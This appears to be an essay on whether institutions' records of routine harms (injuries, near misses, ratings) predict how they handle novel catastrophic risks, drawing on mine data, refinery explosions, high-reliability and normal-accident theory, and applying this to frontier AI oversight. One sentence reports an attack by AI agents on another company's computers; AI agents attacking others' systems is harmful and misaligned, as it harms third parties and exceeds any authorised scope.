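# Does an Institution's Record on Routine Technology Harms Predict How It Handles Novel Catastrophic Risks?

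## The question and three possible answers

Institutions that run or supervise dangerous activities have records of injuries, insp
ection results, fines and ratings. Governments, insurers and the public use these records to decide whom to trust with dangers nobody has faced before, and it is an open question whether they are right to do so. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) describes an American refinery where contract workers had just returned from a lunch honouring their excellent injury record. Shortly afterwards, an explosion during the start-up of a process killed 15 people and injured 180.

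It is hard to say what anyone could fairly have concluded from that injury record over lunch. The record may have reflected a careful workforce that then had terrible luck. It may have had no bearing on explosions, or it may have made people less wary of them.

### The terms

A routine harm is one that recurs often enough for an institution to count it and learn from it, such as a workplace injury or a defective product. A novel catastrophic risk is a possible very large harm of a kind the institution has never, or hardly ever, faced. The two call for different methods, because catastrophes are too rare to supply the data used to manage routine harms. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research at a Danish national laboratory to sort hazards by how often accidents happen and how much damage each one does. Where accidents are small and frequent,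 managers can count the injuries that keep people off work and use the statistics to manage safety. Hotel fires, train collisions and air crashes are rarer, so engineers learn from them one at a time, redesigning after each major accident. Designers cannot wait for a nuclear meltdown before improving a reactor, so they have to predict how an accident would unfold and put several independent defences in its way. Operators can check each defence separately during normal running, but they cannot observe how often all of them would fail together.

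Rasmussen also plotted how often a mature society accepts accidents against how severe they are. On logarithmic axes the line falls at 45 degrees, so people tolerate an accident ten times as severe about a tenth as often. We therefore have the least data on the most severe harms, which are the ones we would most like to forecast.

An event can be rare without being novel, though. LoBianco reports, in a profile of Harvard's Program on Crisis Leadership, that two scholars there, Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, call a hurricane or a big forest fire a "routine" emergency if agencies have trained, planned and stocked up for that kind of event. An emergency is novel if it is extreme in scale, has no precedent, or combines several emergencies at once, as when an earthquake and tsunami set off a nuclear disaster in Japan in 2011. Novelty also depends on who is facing the event. A dangerous virus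 that a high-security laboratory handles daily would be new to a software company.

An institution's record is what it has observably done and suffered, including accidents, inspection results and ratings. The people who compile it choose what to count, and their choice can be narrow. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which the oil company BP set up after the refinery explosion, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other incidents that mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and large releases from the plant, which can kill many people inside and outside it. An injury rate mostly measures personal safety, so a refinery with an excellent injury record can have almost no record on process hazards, which matter most.

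An operator is the organisation that runs the hazardous activity, such as a plant owner, an airline, a bank or an AI company. An overseer sets rules for operators or checks them, as regulators, testing institutes and outside auditors do. An overseer's record is harder to interpret than an operator's, because its successes and failures happen largely inside other organisations. A quiet decade may reflect good supervision, good operators or luck. Overseers also have to assess operators' records, and can misjudge them. Before an offshore blowout killed 11 people in 2010, BP was a finalist for a safety award from the federal agency that supervised offshore drilling. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the award's criteria centred on personal safety.

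### Three hypotheses

The disagreement is about transfer, meaning whether competence with one kind of hazard carries over to another. Under the hypothesis of general competence, transfer is normal. Whatever makes an organisation good at preventing injuries, such as honest reporting or managers who act on bad news, also helps with dangers it has not met, so organisations with good records should tend to handle new dangers well. The hypothesis also predicts that the kind of record should not matter much, which makes it easier to test. A hospital's infection rate should predict how well it copes with a cyberattack, not only with the next infection.

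Domain-specific competence works for one kind of hazard and does not carry over to others. If most competence is like that, an institution with a poor record on routine harms is as likely to handle novel risks well as one with a good record. Howitt, Leonard and Giles (2017), in *Leadership in Routine Emergencies and Crises*, come close to this view when they deny that emergency leadership is a single skill or a uniform set of organisational competences. In LoBianco's account, agencies built for routine emergencies usually pick leaders with proven expertise and give them a chain of command. A true crisis calls for improvisation and collaborative decisions, since nobody is an expert in all of it. This is a reason to expect that competence transfers weakly, but it does not show that none transfers. The argument rests on case studies and years of teaching, without a count of which agencies did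 well, and Howitt and Leonard believe that leaders can learn both ways of working.

The possibility of reversal is that the institutions with the best records handle new dangers worst, either because a good record breeds complacency or because a bad one forces reform. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel warned that time without a process accident "may contribute to a dangerous and growing sense of complacency". It also found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. Practised skill could also become a handicap if Howitt and Leonard are right that ordinary ways of reacting can be counter-productive in a crisis. The claim that a bad record forces reform could be false even if the claim about complacency is true. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, offshore companies and their regulator had still not absorbed the lessons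 of the refinery explosion five years later, although onshore refining was moving towards better indicators by 2012.

The refinery story is not enough to choose between these hypotheses. It fits domain-specific competence, since care about falls did not prevent an explosion. It also fits reversal, since the good injury figures may have made people less alert. And it does not rule out general competence, which allows for unlucky exceptions. Progress would also require knowing how many refineries with poor injury records exploded.

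### Predicting and causing

An institution's record on routine harms can predict well how it handles catastrophic risks even if no skill carries over from one to the other. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference between prediction and causation with two policymakers. One sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain. The other faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worth the money only if dancing causes rain.

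The same point has a compact mathematical form. Write $X_0$ for the decision, $Y$ for the outcome (here rain) and $\pi$ for the payoff. The value of changing the decision a little is

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The term $\partial\pi/\partial X_0$ is the direct effect of the decision on the payoff. It depends on $Y$ (an umbrella is worth more when it rains), so estimating it requires a prediction of $Y$. The factor $\partial Y/\partial X_0$ is the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. Carrying an umbrella is a pure prediction problem because umbrellas don't affect rain, so $\partial Y/\partial X_0$ is zero. A rain dance can help only by bringing rain, so $\partial\pi/\partial X_0$ is zero and the problem is purely causal.

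Choosing an overseer resembles hiring a teacher, and Kleinberg and colleagues count the question of which teacher will add the most value as a prediction problem. The chooser wants to know which candidate will do well. An agency's record can help predict that even if agencies with good records do well only because they have money, and their everyday skill contributes nothing. But if a plant manager tightens the rules on ladders in the hope of preventing explosions, the new rules will help only if skill at preventing falls carries over to preventing explosions.

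Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traces the difference to the gap between theoretical concepts and the data that researchers use in their place. Competence is a concept, and an injury rate is a number that reflects it imperfectly. When a fitted model $\hat f$ forecasts $Y$ from some measurement $x$, the expected squared error splits into

$$\text{EPE} = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \text{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x))$$

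$\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the noise that would remain under a perfect model. The bias comes from using the wrong model, and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x))$ comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. Someone testing a theory wants the smallest bias, while a forecaster wants the smallest total error and may accept a false simplification to get it. A wrong model can therefore sometimes predict better than the correct one. Samples of catastrophes are tiny, so a crude star rating could conceivably forecast better than a truer, more elaborate theory of safety culture.

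People trust a forecasting method when it is right about new cases. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, tried to predict which patients would die between one and 12 months after a hip or knee replacement, too soon to benefit much from it. They fitted their model to 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. At the overall death rate of 4.2 per cent, nearly 1,400 of the test patients would have died in that window. For a kind of catastrophe that has not happened yet, there are no cases to test on. The forecaster has to take a relation found in other disasters and make a causal argument that it will hold for this one. If money was what linked good records to good outcomes, the relation will not hold for dangers that money does not help with.

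### Telling the hypotheses apart

Much of the statistical evidence consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two quantities move together. At +1 they rise together along a straight line, at −1 one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. If mines with fewer minor injuries also tended to have fewer deaths, the correlation between the two rates would be positive. When higher scores mean better performance on both the routine record and the later handling of a new danger, general competence predicts a positive correlation, domain-specific competence predicts one near zero, and reversal predicts a negative one.

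A correlation near zero is the hardest result to interpret. The study may have been too small to detect a relationship, since a correlation must reach about 0.44 with 20 institutions, or about 0.2 with 100, to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Opposite effects may also cancel out, if complacency leads some well-rated institutions to fail while general competence helps others succeed. Modest positive correlations should be read cautiously too, because a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the variation in outcomes.

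Confounding is a misleading association between two things, produced by a third that affects both. A rich company can pay for machine guards and also for engineers who study explosions, so few injuries and few explosions would go together even if skill at preventing one didn't help prevent the other. The usual remedy is to compare similar institutions, for instance by checking whether, among large, old refineries, those with better injury records also have fewer fires. This accounts only for the confounders that researchers have measured.

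It also changes the question. Suppose a record no longer predicts anything once researchers compare only companies of equal wealth. That counts against transfer, but the record can still help an official make forecasts, though only if the official doesn't already know the companies' finances. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on statistics in health research, compares this distinction to the one between prognosis and treatment. Analysts can use the same kind of model for either purpose, but they have to apply it and interpret the results differently.

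A natural experiment is a real event that affects many institutions at once, so researchers can compare their outcomes with their earlier records. When an epidemic reaches every nursing home in a country within a few months, the inspectors' ratings from the year before are already on file and can't be revised in hindsight. This method guards against selecting only the disasters that make a good story, but it doesn't eliminate confounding. In a textbook natural experiment, something close to chance determines which institutions are exposed to the event. Here all of them are exposed, and whatever made their earlier records good or bad may also have affected their outcomes.

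### Why it matters for frontier AI

Somebody has to choose who oversees frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, before the worst harms have happened, when the only available records concern lesser harms. Oversight arrangements are already being made. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an accord of voluntary safety commitments that six American companies signed in September 2026, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a bill in Congress would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would start with no record. People already argue from the companies' own records. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety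 Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reviews that summer's security breaches and misuse, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company's computers. If competence is general, those incidents are also evidence that the companies would handle catastrophic risks badly. If it is domain-specific, they are evidence mainly about computer security, and if reversal holds, they may end up forcing the companies to reform.

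## Why skill with everyday harms might or might not carry over

Skill at preventing falls can carry over to preventing explosions only if some part of the organisation helps prevent both. The management system may do this. A plant that logs every overdue repair and makes someone sign for it can handle a worn pressure valve the same way as a worn ladder. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe organisations as storing what they learn in routines, which include rules, technologies and shared beliefs. Routines can outlast the people who carry them out, which is one reason to expect an organisation's record to help predict its future performance.

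A habit of reporting bad news may matter even more for new dangers than for familiar ones. No inspection checklist covers a new danger, so someone has to notice something odd and feel able to mention it. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a review of research on dependable organisations, describes a firm that discourages middle managers from raising concerns as being in "a pre-catastrophe situation".

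Good staff could also help with both kinds of hazard. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, note that experienced, well-trained people do better on average and produce fewer surprises. They also cite evidence from manufacturing that lessons pass from one operating unit to another and may spill over between activities. They are more guarded about new fields, noting that organisations judge the importance of an emerging technology better if they already have some competence in it. A software company facing its first dangerous virus would lack that competence.

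All of this could be true of a plant that tracks its ladders well but has never listed the parts whose failure would cause an explosion. It is also easy to invoke culture after an accident. Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, observes that "safety culture" has become a common trope, both as an explanation for accidents and as a recipe for improvement. To support a forecast, someone has to specify the helpful habits before an accident and then look for them.

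### High-reliability organisations

According to Roberts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that had few accidents over long periods despite obvious hazards, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, in the mid-1980s. Karl Weick soon joined them. La Porte and Roberts found that these organisations had technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety, attention to problems and an eagerness to learn. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

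Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, shifted attention from how high-reliability organisations are built to what their members do from moment to moment, which they called collective mindfulness. They listed five habits: people dwell on possible failures, resist simple explanations, watch operations closely, prepare to recover from mishaps and defer to whoever knows most. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, senior NASA managers dismissed evidence that foam had struck it during lift-off, because foam had struck earlier shuttles too. *High reliability organizations* treats this as a failure to resist simple explanations.

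These habits are the best argument for general competence because none of them is specific to one hazard. People who notice faint signs of trouble on a flight deck might also notice them in a laboratory.

But *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the researchers chose organisations for their good safety records. Studying only safe organisations can't show that their habits produced those records, because accident-prone organisations may have had the same habits. The settings were also unusual. La Porte and a co-author described people who knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing". Carrier aviation had changed slowly over nearly 75 years, and the researchers watched it in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather with little consequence. NASA managers, by contrast, said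 that safety came first but gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline.

Novel catastrophic risks tend to come with the opposite conditions: incomplete knowledge, changing technology and safety competing with other goals. Even the sailor's power to stop a landing depends on everyone knowing which action is safe. Leveson and colleagues contrast the sailor's situation with a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. With a new danger, it is possible that nobody knows which action is safe.

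Defenders of the theory can answer that outsiders could score organisations on the five habits before anything goes wrong, which would remove the bias of choosing only successes. They can also answer that the habits will differ from place to place. Roberts (2018), for example, expects highly reliable integrated healthcare systems to work very differently from the classic cases. The second reply is fair, but it weakens the case for relying on records. If each field needs its own version of the habits, an organisation that has mastered one version still has to work out another for a new field.

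### Accidents that come from the design

The Berkeley work was partly a reply to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed the theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident, however careful its operators are. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if a failure spreads before operators have time to understand it. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is one more part that can interact with the others. If Perrow is right, a company's record with a simple system is nearly worthless as a guide to how it would run a complex, tightly coupled one.

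The accident figures do not fit Perrow's classification of industries. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems and manufacturing as simple and loosely coupled. Leveson and colleagues point out that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years and that commercial aircraft have very few accidents, while oil refineries and chemical plants have many. Perrow acknowledged in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's complexity from its accidents, and saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity".

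The good figures may partly reflect luck. Sagan's *Limits of Safety* uses American security archives to document a series of near-catastrophes with nuclear weapons and bombers. But optimists can cite the same cases, because in each one something stopped a serious failure from becoming a catastrophe.

Leveson and colleagues offer a better way to save the theory, which is to classify designs instead of industries. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. On this account, accidents are "normal" for some designs and avoidable for others, even within one industry.

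Skill in design might carry over to new technologies even when skill in preventing breakdowns does not. Engineers who habitually replace toxic materials with harmless ones, or keep dangerous processes apart, can apply the same methods to hazards they have never met. Making every part dependable is not enough. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs, they sent out brief false signals, as engineers had expected. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. Every part had worked as specified, so even an excellent record of preventing component failures would not have predicted the crash.

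### Learning from events that rarely happen

Organisations improve most at things they do repeatedly. Levitt and March describe research on aircraft production which found that the labour cost of the $n$th airframe roughly follows

$$C_n = C_1 n^{-a}$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the first and $a$ is a constant. If $a$ is 0.32, every doubling of output cuts the cost by about a fifth, and the thousandth airframe costs 11 per cent as much as the first. A company can move along a similar curve with minor injuries. With catastrophes of a given kind, $n$ is usually zero.

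*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examined how organisations try to learn from infrequent events and concluded that their methods don't guarantee valid knowledge, or even agreement on what happened. Levinthal and March expect people who learn from experience to underestimate the likelihood of rare events. Years without a disaster make nuclear safety engineers overconfident, because disasters are rare even when precautions are poor. For the same reason, Levinthal and March suggest, scientists underestimate their chances of making a major discovery.

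An organisation can learn before it has a disaster of its own, though, by studying near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not), learning from other companies' accidents and rehearsing imagined ones. Advocates of high reliability recommend all three. But people can take a near miss as proof that the defences work, and participants in laboratory experiments have done so too.

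The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this can happen to a whole organisation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing seven people, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster joint on a cold morning. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but each time the shuttle had returned safely, and they came to accept more damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It happened even though engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures for reviewing problems. On paper, such an organisation has an excellent record of dealing with anomalies. Managers were also falsely reassured by a backup seal. Leveson and colleagues note that managers expected the second O-ring to hold if the first one failed, but the first failure caused the second.

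Critics can fairly say that this is hindsight. Engineers accept small departures from specifications all the time, and most do no harm. Leveson and colleagues similarly point out that workers who depart from set procedures sometimes prevent an accident and sometimes cause one. The information needed to tell these cases apart usually arrives too late. However, an auditor could ask in advance whether the engineers relaxed the limit because they had found out what causes the damage, or only because the last flight landed safely. The foam strikes on *Columbia* fit the same pattern, 17 years later at the same agency. They add little independent support for Vaughan's theory, but they are evidence against the hope that a disaster reliably forces reform.

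Success can also leave an organisation stuck with an inferior procedure, which Levitt and March call a competency trap. The organisation gets good results from the procedure, so it uses it more and gets better at it, and never practises a superior one enough to make it worth using. Their examples are the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine. Similarly, a company that has cut injuries by counting them and coaching its workers might keep relying on those methods when the danger is an explosion, because its first attempts at analysing explosions are slow and clumsy.

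Levitt and March say that the trap is unlikely to hold where the new procedure is much better than the old one. This exception could apply to catastrophic risks, where the wrong method could be ruinous, but only if the organisation discovers the difference first. That is difficult because a method for preventing rare disasters can look fine for decades whether or not it works.

Confidence may carry over to new fields more easily than competence. Levinthal and March argue that organisations that generalise from fields they have mastered will greatly overestimate their chances in others. Promotion makes this worse because the people who reach the top have, on average, been luckier than they should expect to be in future. *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005) tested a version of this idea on mergers between American banks and found that the more highly managers rated the success of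 their earlier acquisitions, the worse the current one turned out.

That result alone could be regression to the mean, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Zollo therefore checked whether the relation grew stronger as managers gained experience, as it should if experience builds confidence faster than skill, and found that it did. The effect was weaker in banks whose past mergers had been more varied and in those that wrote down what they had learned. Mergers are very different from meltdowns, but the finding suggests that a record of handling many different hazards is probably better evidence about a new one than an equally clean record with a single hazard.

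### Effort goes where the measurement is

Even an organisation with the right skills may not apply them to catastrophes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants a worker to do two things but can measure only one of them. Their main example is a teacher who should teach both basic skills, which tests measure, and creative thinking, which they don't. The best payment per unit of measured performance is

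$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly extra effort on each task becomes more burdensome, and $C_{12}$ describes how much effort on one adds to the burden of the other. $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measurement. The denominator is always positive, so whether a reward is a good idea depends on the sign of the numerator.

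Suppose a refinery can measure effort to prevent injuries but not effort to prevent explosions. If the two compete for attention, $C_{12}$ is positive, and a bonus for preventing injuries would reduce injuries but lead to more explosions. If effort against explosions is worth three times as much at the margin ($B_2 = 3B_1$) and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is one half, the numerator is $B_1 - 1.5B_1$. This is negative, so the employer should not pay the bonus.

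If the tasks help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the conclusion reverses. For example, inspecting a pipe for leaks may also reveal a loose handrail, in which case rewarding low injury rates also encourages work to prevent explosions. The model allows for both cases but doesn't show which one holds in refineries. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from elsewhere, such as electronics companies, which tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. BP's misplaced trust in its injury rates suggests that the tasks compete, but one company's experience isn't enough to show that they generally do.

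Rewards can also make the record inaccurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who passed test answers to pupils in 1989 to get a better performance rating. A bonus for low injury counts gives workers a similar reason not to report injuries, and workers who learn to hide minor injuries may also hide signs of a more serious hazard, such as a leaking valve.

Another remedy in the model is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A refinery could have separate teams for injuries and explosions, and pay only the injury team by results. This would protect the work on explosions, but it would also make the injury record less useful to an outsider trying to judge that work, because the record would mostly reflect what the injury team did.

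### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an institution has gone $n$ years without a catastrophe, and that the chance $p$ of one is the same every year and independent between years. The chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that the run does not make implausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty clean years leave an upper bound of about 10 per cent a year (9.5 per cent without the approximation). The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger* without losing a crew, which left a bound of about 12 per cent per flight. To get the bound down to one in 10,000 a year takes 30,000 clean years. Pooling 100 plants for 30 years gives 3,000, but only if the plants are alike and their risks independent.

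The rule covers an event that someone has already named, such as a meltdown. The probability of kinds of event that nobody has seen is harder to estimate. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) considers the total probability of all the outcomes that a sample has missed. It proves that no method can estimate this total to within a given proportion of its true value without further assumptions about how the probabilities are distributed. An estimate might differ from the true value by only a small amount, because both are small, and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

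Forecasters therefore have to assume some structure, and a simple one is that institutions are either careful or careless. Suppose that half are careful, with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and the other half have a 3 per cent chance. Before looking at any records, the expected risk is 2 per cent. Suppose also that 80 per cent of careful institutions and 40 per cent of careless ones have a clean routine record. By Bayes' rule, an institution with a clean record is careful with probability

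$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Its expected risk is $\frac{2}{3} \times 1\% + \frac{1}{3} \times 3\%$, or about 1.67 per cent.

This assumes that an institution which is careful about routine harms is always careful about catastrophes. Suppose instead that it has only a 75 per cent chance of being so, and that a routinely careless institution has a 25 per cent chance. The routinely careful ones now have an average risk of 1.5 per cent and the careless ones 2.5 per cent, and a clean record lowers the expected risk only to about 1.83 per cent. Writing $q$ for the 75 per cent, and keeping $1-q$ for the careless institutions, the results for different values are:

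| Chance $q$ that routine care extends to catastrophes | Yearly risk after a clean record | Yearly risk after a poor record |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (complete transfer) | 1.67% | 2.50% |
| 75% (partial transfer) | 1.83% | 2.25% |
| 50% (no transfer) | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 25% (reversal) | 2.17% | 1.75% |

The fall in risk after a clean record is a product of three factors:

$$(2q - 1) \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \times (3\% - 1\%)$$

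How well a routine record predicts catastrophic risk depends on the strength of transfer, how far the record shifts the odds that an institution is careful, and how much care affects the risk of catastrophe. If any of these is zero, the record is useless as a predictor. More evidence about routine harms can improve only the second. With $q$ at 75 per cent, even a record that proved an institution was careful about everyday harms could not bring its expected risk below 1.5 per cent.

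The theories concern different factors. If Perrow is right, the gap between 1 and 3 per cent is smaller, because care makes less difference to an accident that the design makes inevitable. Hidden injuries make a clean record weaker evidence of care. If 70 per cent of careless institutions could show one, the risk under complete transfer would fall only to 1.93 per cent. The high-reliability habits, if they are real and general, raise $q$, and competency traps lower it. The starting odds also matter. If 90 per cent of institutions were careful to begin with, a clean record would lower the risk only from 1.2 to about 1.1 per cent, again under complete transfer.

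Even so, routine records can be more informative than the absence of catastrophe. With complete transfer, a clean routine record shifts the odds that an institution is careful as much as 34 years without a catastrophe would. If $q$ is 75 per cent, the record is equivalent to about 16 years. An official who has to choose next month can't wait that long, so it makes sense to look at the routine record. But 75 per cent is an invented figure, and none of the theories supplies a better one. Estimating $q$ requires data on institutions whose routine records were documented before a more serious danger arrived.

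## Do small accidents predict large ones? Studies of mines, chemical plants and airlines

Safety managers have long assumed that small accidents predict large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio based on tens of thousands of industrial accidents: for every major injury, there were 29 minor injuries and 300 events that hurt nobody. Drawn in layers with the major injury on top, the ratio became known as the safety triangle. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, describe two claims that grew out of it. The first is that lesser events outnumber serious ones in a regular proportion. The second is that the same failings cause both, so a company that investigates its cuts and near misses will also prevent deaths.

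Minor accidents could outnumber serious ones even if the two have different causes. Suppose someone pools the records of a warehouse, where workers often strain their backs but nobody dies, with those of an explosives factory that has few strains and an occasional fatal blast. The combined figures form a triangle, with many minor injuries and few deaths, but preventing every strained back at the warehouse would not prevent a blast at the factory. Heinrich's figures may have this problem. According to *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020), it is unclear whether they came from a single establishment or a whole industry.

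Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original data are not available. Rebbitt, a safety professional, doubts the ratio and suspects that it differs between organisations, but thinks that tracking such ratios may still be useful. Studies disagree on whether more and less serious events have the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found distinct causes for fatal and non-fatal accidents, and another, of British railways, that found similar causes for near misses and accidents.

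### Personal and process safety

The claim about causes looks weakest in plants that handle dangerous chemicals, which can have good personal safety (few falls) but poor process safety (a high risk of explosions). BP's refinery at Texas City and the gas plant at Longford in Australia both had reassuring injury figures before they exploded. But a few striking cases can't show how closely personal and process safety are related in general.

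Clay, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Safety & Process Safety*, looked for overlap between the two in the files of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety. In one case, a worker at a chemical site climbed through an unlocked hatch, apparently fell from a roof and broke a rib. This could have happened in almost any industry and offers no obvious lesson for preventing explosions. In another case, a whisky distillery lost about 2,000 litres of strong alcohol through a smashed sight glass. A containment basin caught the liquid, nothing ignited and nobody was hurt, so the spill would not have appeared in the distillery's injury record.

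A third case belongs to both kinds. Two workers breathed chlorine after pumps and seals failed and the gas flowed backwards along a water pipe into an open tank. The company had analysed the plant's hazards several times but had not considered this backflow. It reported the event as two injuries and argued that it would not have had to report the leak if nobody had been hurt.

Injury records contain some information about process safety, but the sample is skewed because, as Clay and colleagues point out, injuries happen where people are. A gas compressor station that normally has no staff can endanger its neighbours for years without injuring a worker, and an undersized relief valve may hurt nobody until it is needed. But they also observe that poorly managed organisations tend to manage everything poorly, and that decisions about money and staff affect both worker safety and process safety.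 If so, plants with many injuries should also have more fires and releases, even when the immediate causes differ.

### Mines

American mines are a good place to test the triangle because every mine must report its deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events to a federal agency, and keeps the same identification number from year to year. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012 to see whether lesser events in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. They found 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year. The average mine was active for about eight of those years, so roughly one mine in 300 had a death in any one year.

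Their fullest model is

$$\log\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = B_0 + B_1 D_{i,t-1} + B_2 L_{i,t-1} + B_3 R_{i,t-1} + B_4 N_{i,t-1} + B_5 \log H_{it}$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the probability that mine $i$ has at least one death in year $t$. The next four terms count the previous year's events: permanently disabling injuries ($D$), injuries that cost working days or restricted the worker's duties ($L$), other reportable injuries ($R$) and reportable events that injured nobody ($N$), which Yorio and Moore treat as near misses. $H$ is hours worked. The odds of a death are $p/(1-p)$, and raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which one more event multiplies those odds. An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship. Deaths are rare enough that their odds and probability are almost the same.

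Yorio and Moore tested each kind of event alone, without accounting for the size of the mine. Each additional disabling injury was associated with 6.63 times the odds of a death the next year. Much of that relationship comes from size, because a mine with 1,000 workers will have more injuries and more deaths than a mine with five, even if every worker faces the same risk. When they controlled for hours worked and included all four kinds of event in one model, the odds ratio for a disabling injury fell to 1.37. Doubling the hours worked multiplied the odds by about 1.7, more than one extra event of any kind did.

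The table gives the odds ratios from both models and from *Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on later years.

| One more event in the previous year | 2000–2012, no adjustment | 2000–2012, adjusted for hours and other events | 2006–2017, adjusted for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | not significant |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.02 |
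| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Moore and colleagues reanalysed the same 2000–2012 data for readers in the mining industry. They treat the unadjusted and adjusted figures as upper and lower bounds, since adjusting for hours can also remove part of a real effect. But the adjusted figures are the better guide for judging a mine's record, because an inspector already knows the mine's size and wants to know what its injuries add to the prediction.

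These numbers only partly support the triangle. Disabling injuries have the largest effect, but injuries that cost working days predict deaths no better than milder ones. Yorio and Moore also estimate from the unadjusted figures that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one disabling injury. This seems to be a mistake, because effects multiply in this kind of model. Multiplying 1.08 by itself 25 times already gives more than 6.63, so the equivalent number is about 25, or about 16 with the adjusted figures. The ratio changes with the adjustment, and Yorio and Moore themselves conclude that it is not fixed.

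The pattern was clearer when Yorio and Moore sorted mines by the number of working days lost or restricted through injury. Compared with mines that lost none, those that lost more than 100 days had 17.34 times the odds of a death the next year, or 2.69 times after adjustment for hours. For mines that lost 17 to 100 days the adjusted figure was 1.75, and for those that lost 16 or fewer there was no significant difference. These results probably overstate somewhat how well the record predicts deaths, because Yorio and Moore tried various groupings before choosing those where the effect changed noticeably. Even at face value, an odds ratio of 2.69 would raise a risk of one in 300 to only about one in 112. An inspector who visited only mines with bad records would find more of the dangerous ones, but nearly all the mines visited would have had no death that year anyway.

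Another problem is that the model adjusts for a mine's size but not its type. Nearly half of the mines produced sand and gravel, and a fifth produced coal. About three-quarters of the near misses were roof falls, which can't happen in an open gravel pit. Mines averaged 1.21 near misses per 200,000 hours worked before a fatal year, compared with 0.18 before other years. Some of that difference must arise because underground mines have more roof falls and are also more dangerous in other ways. Comparing only underground coal mines would be a fairer test of whether a mine's record reflects its management.

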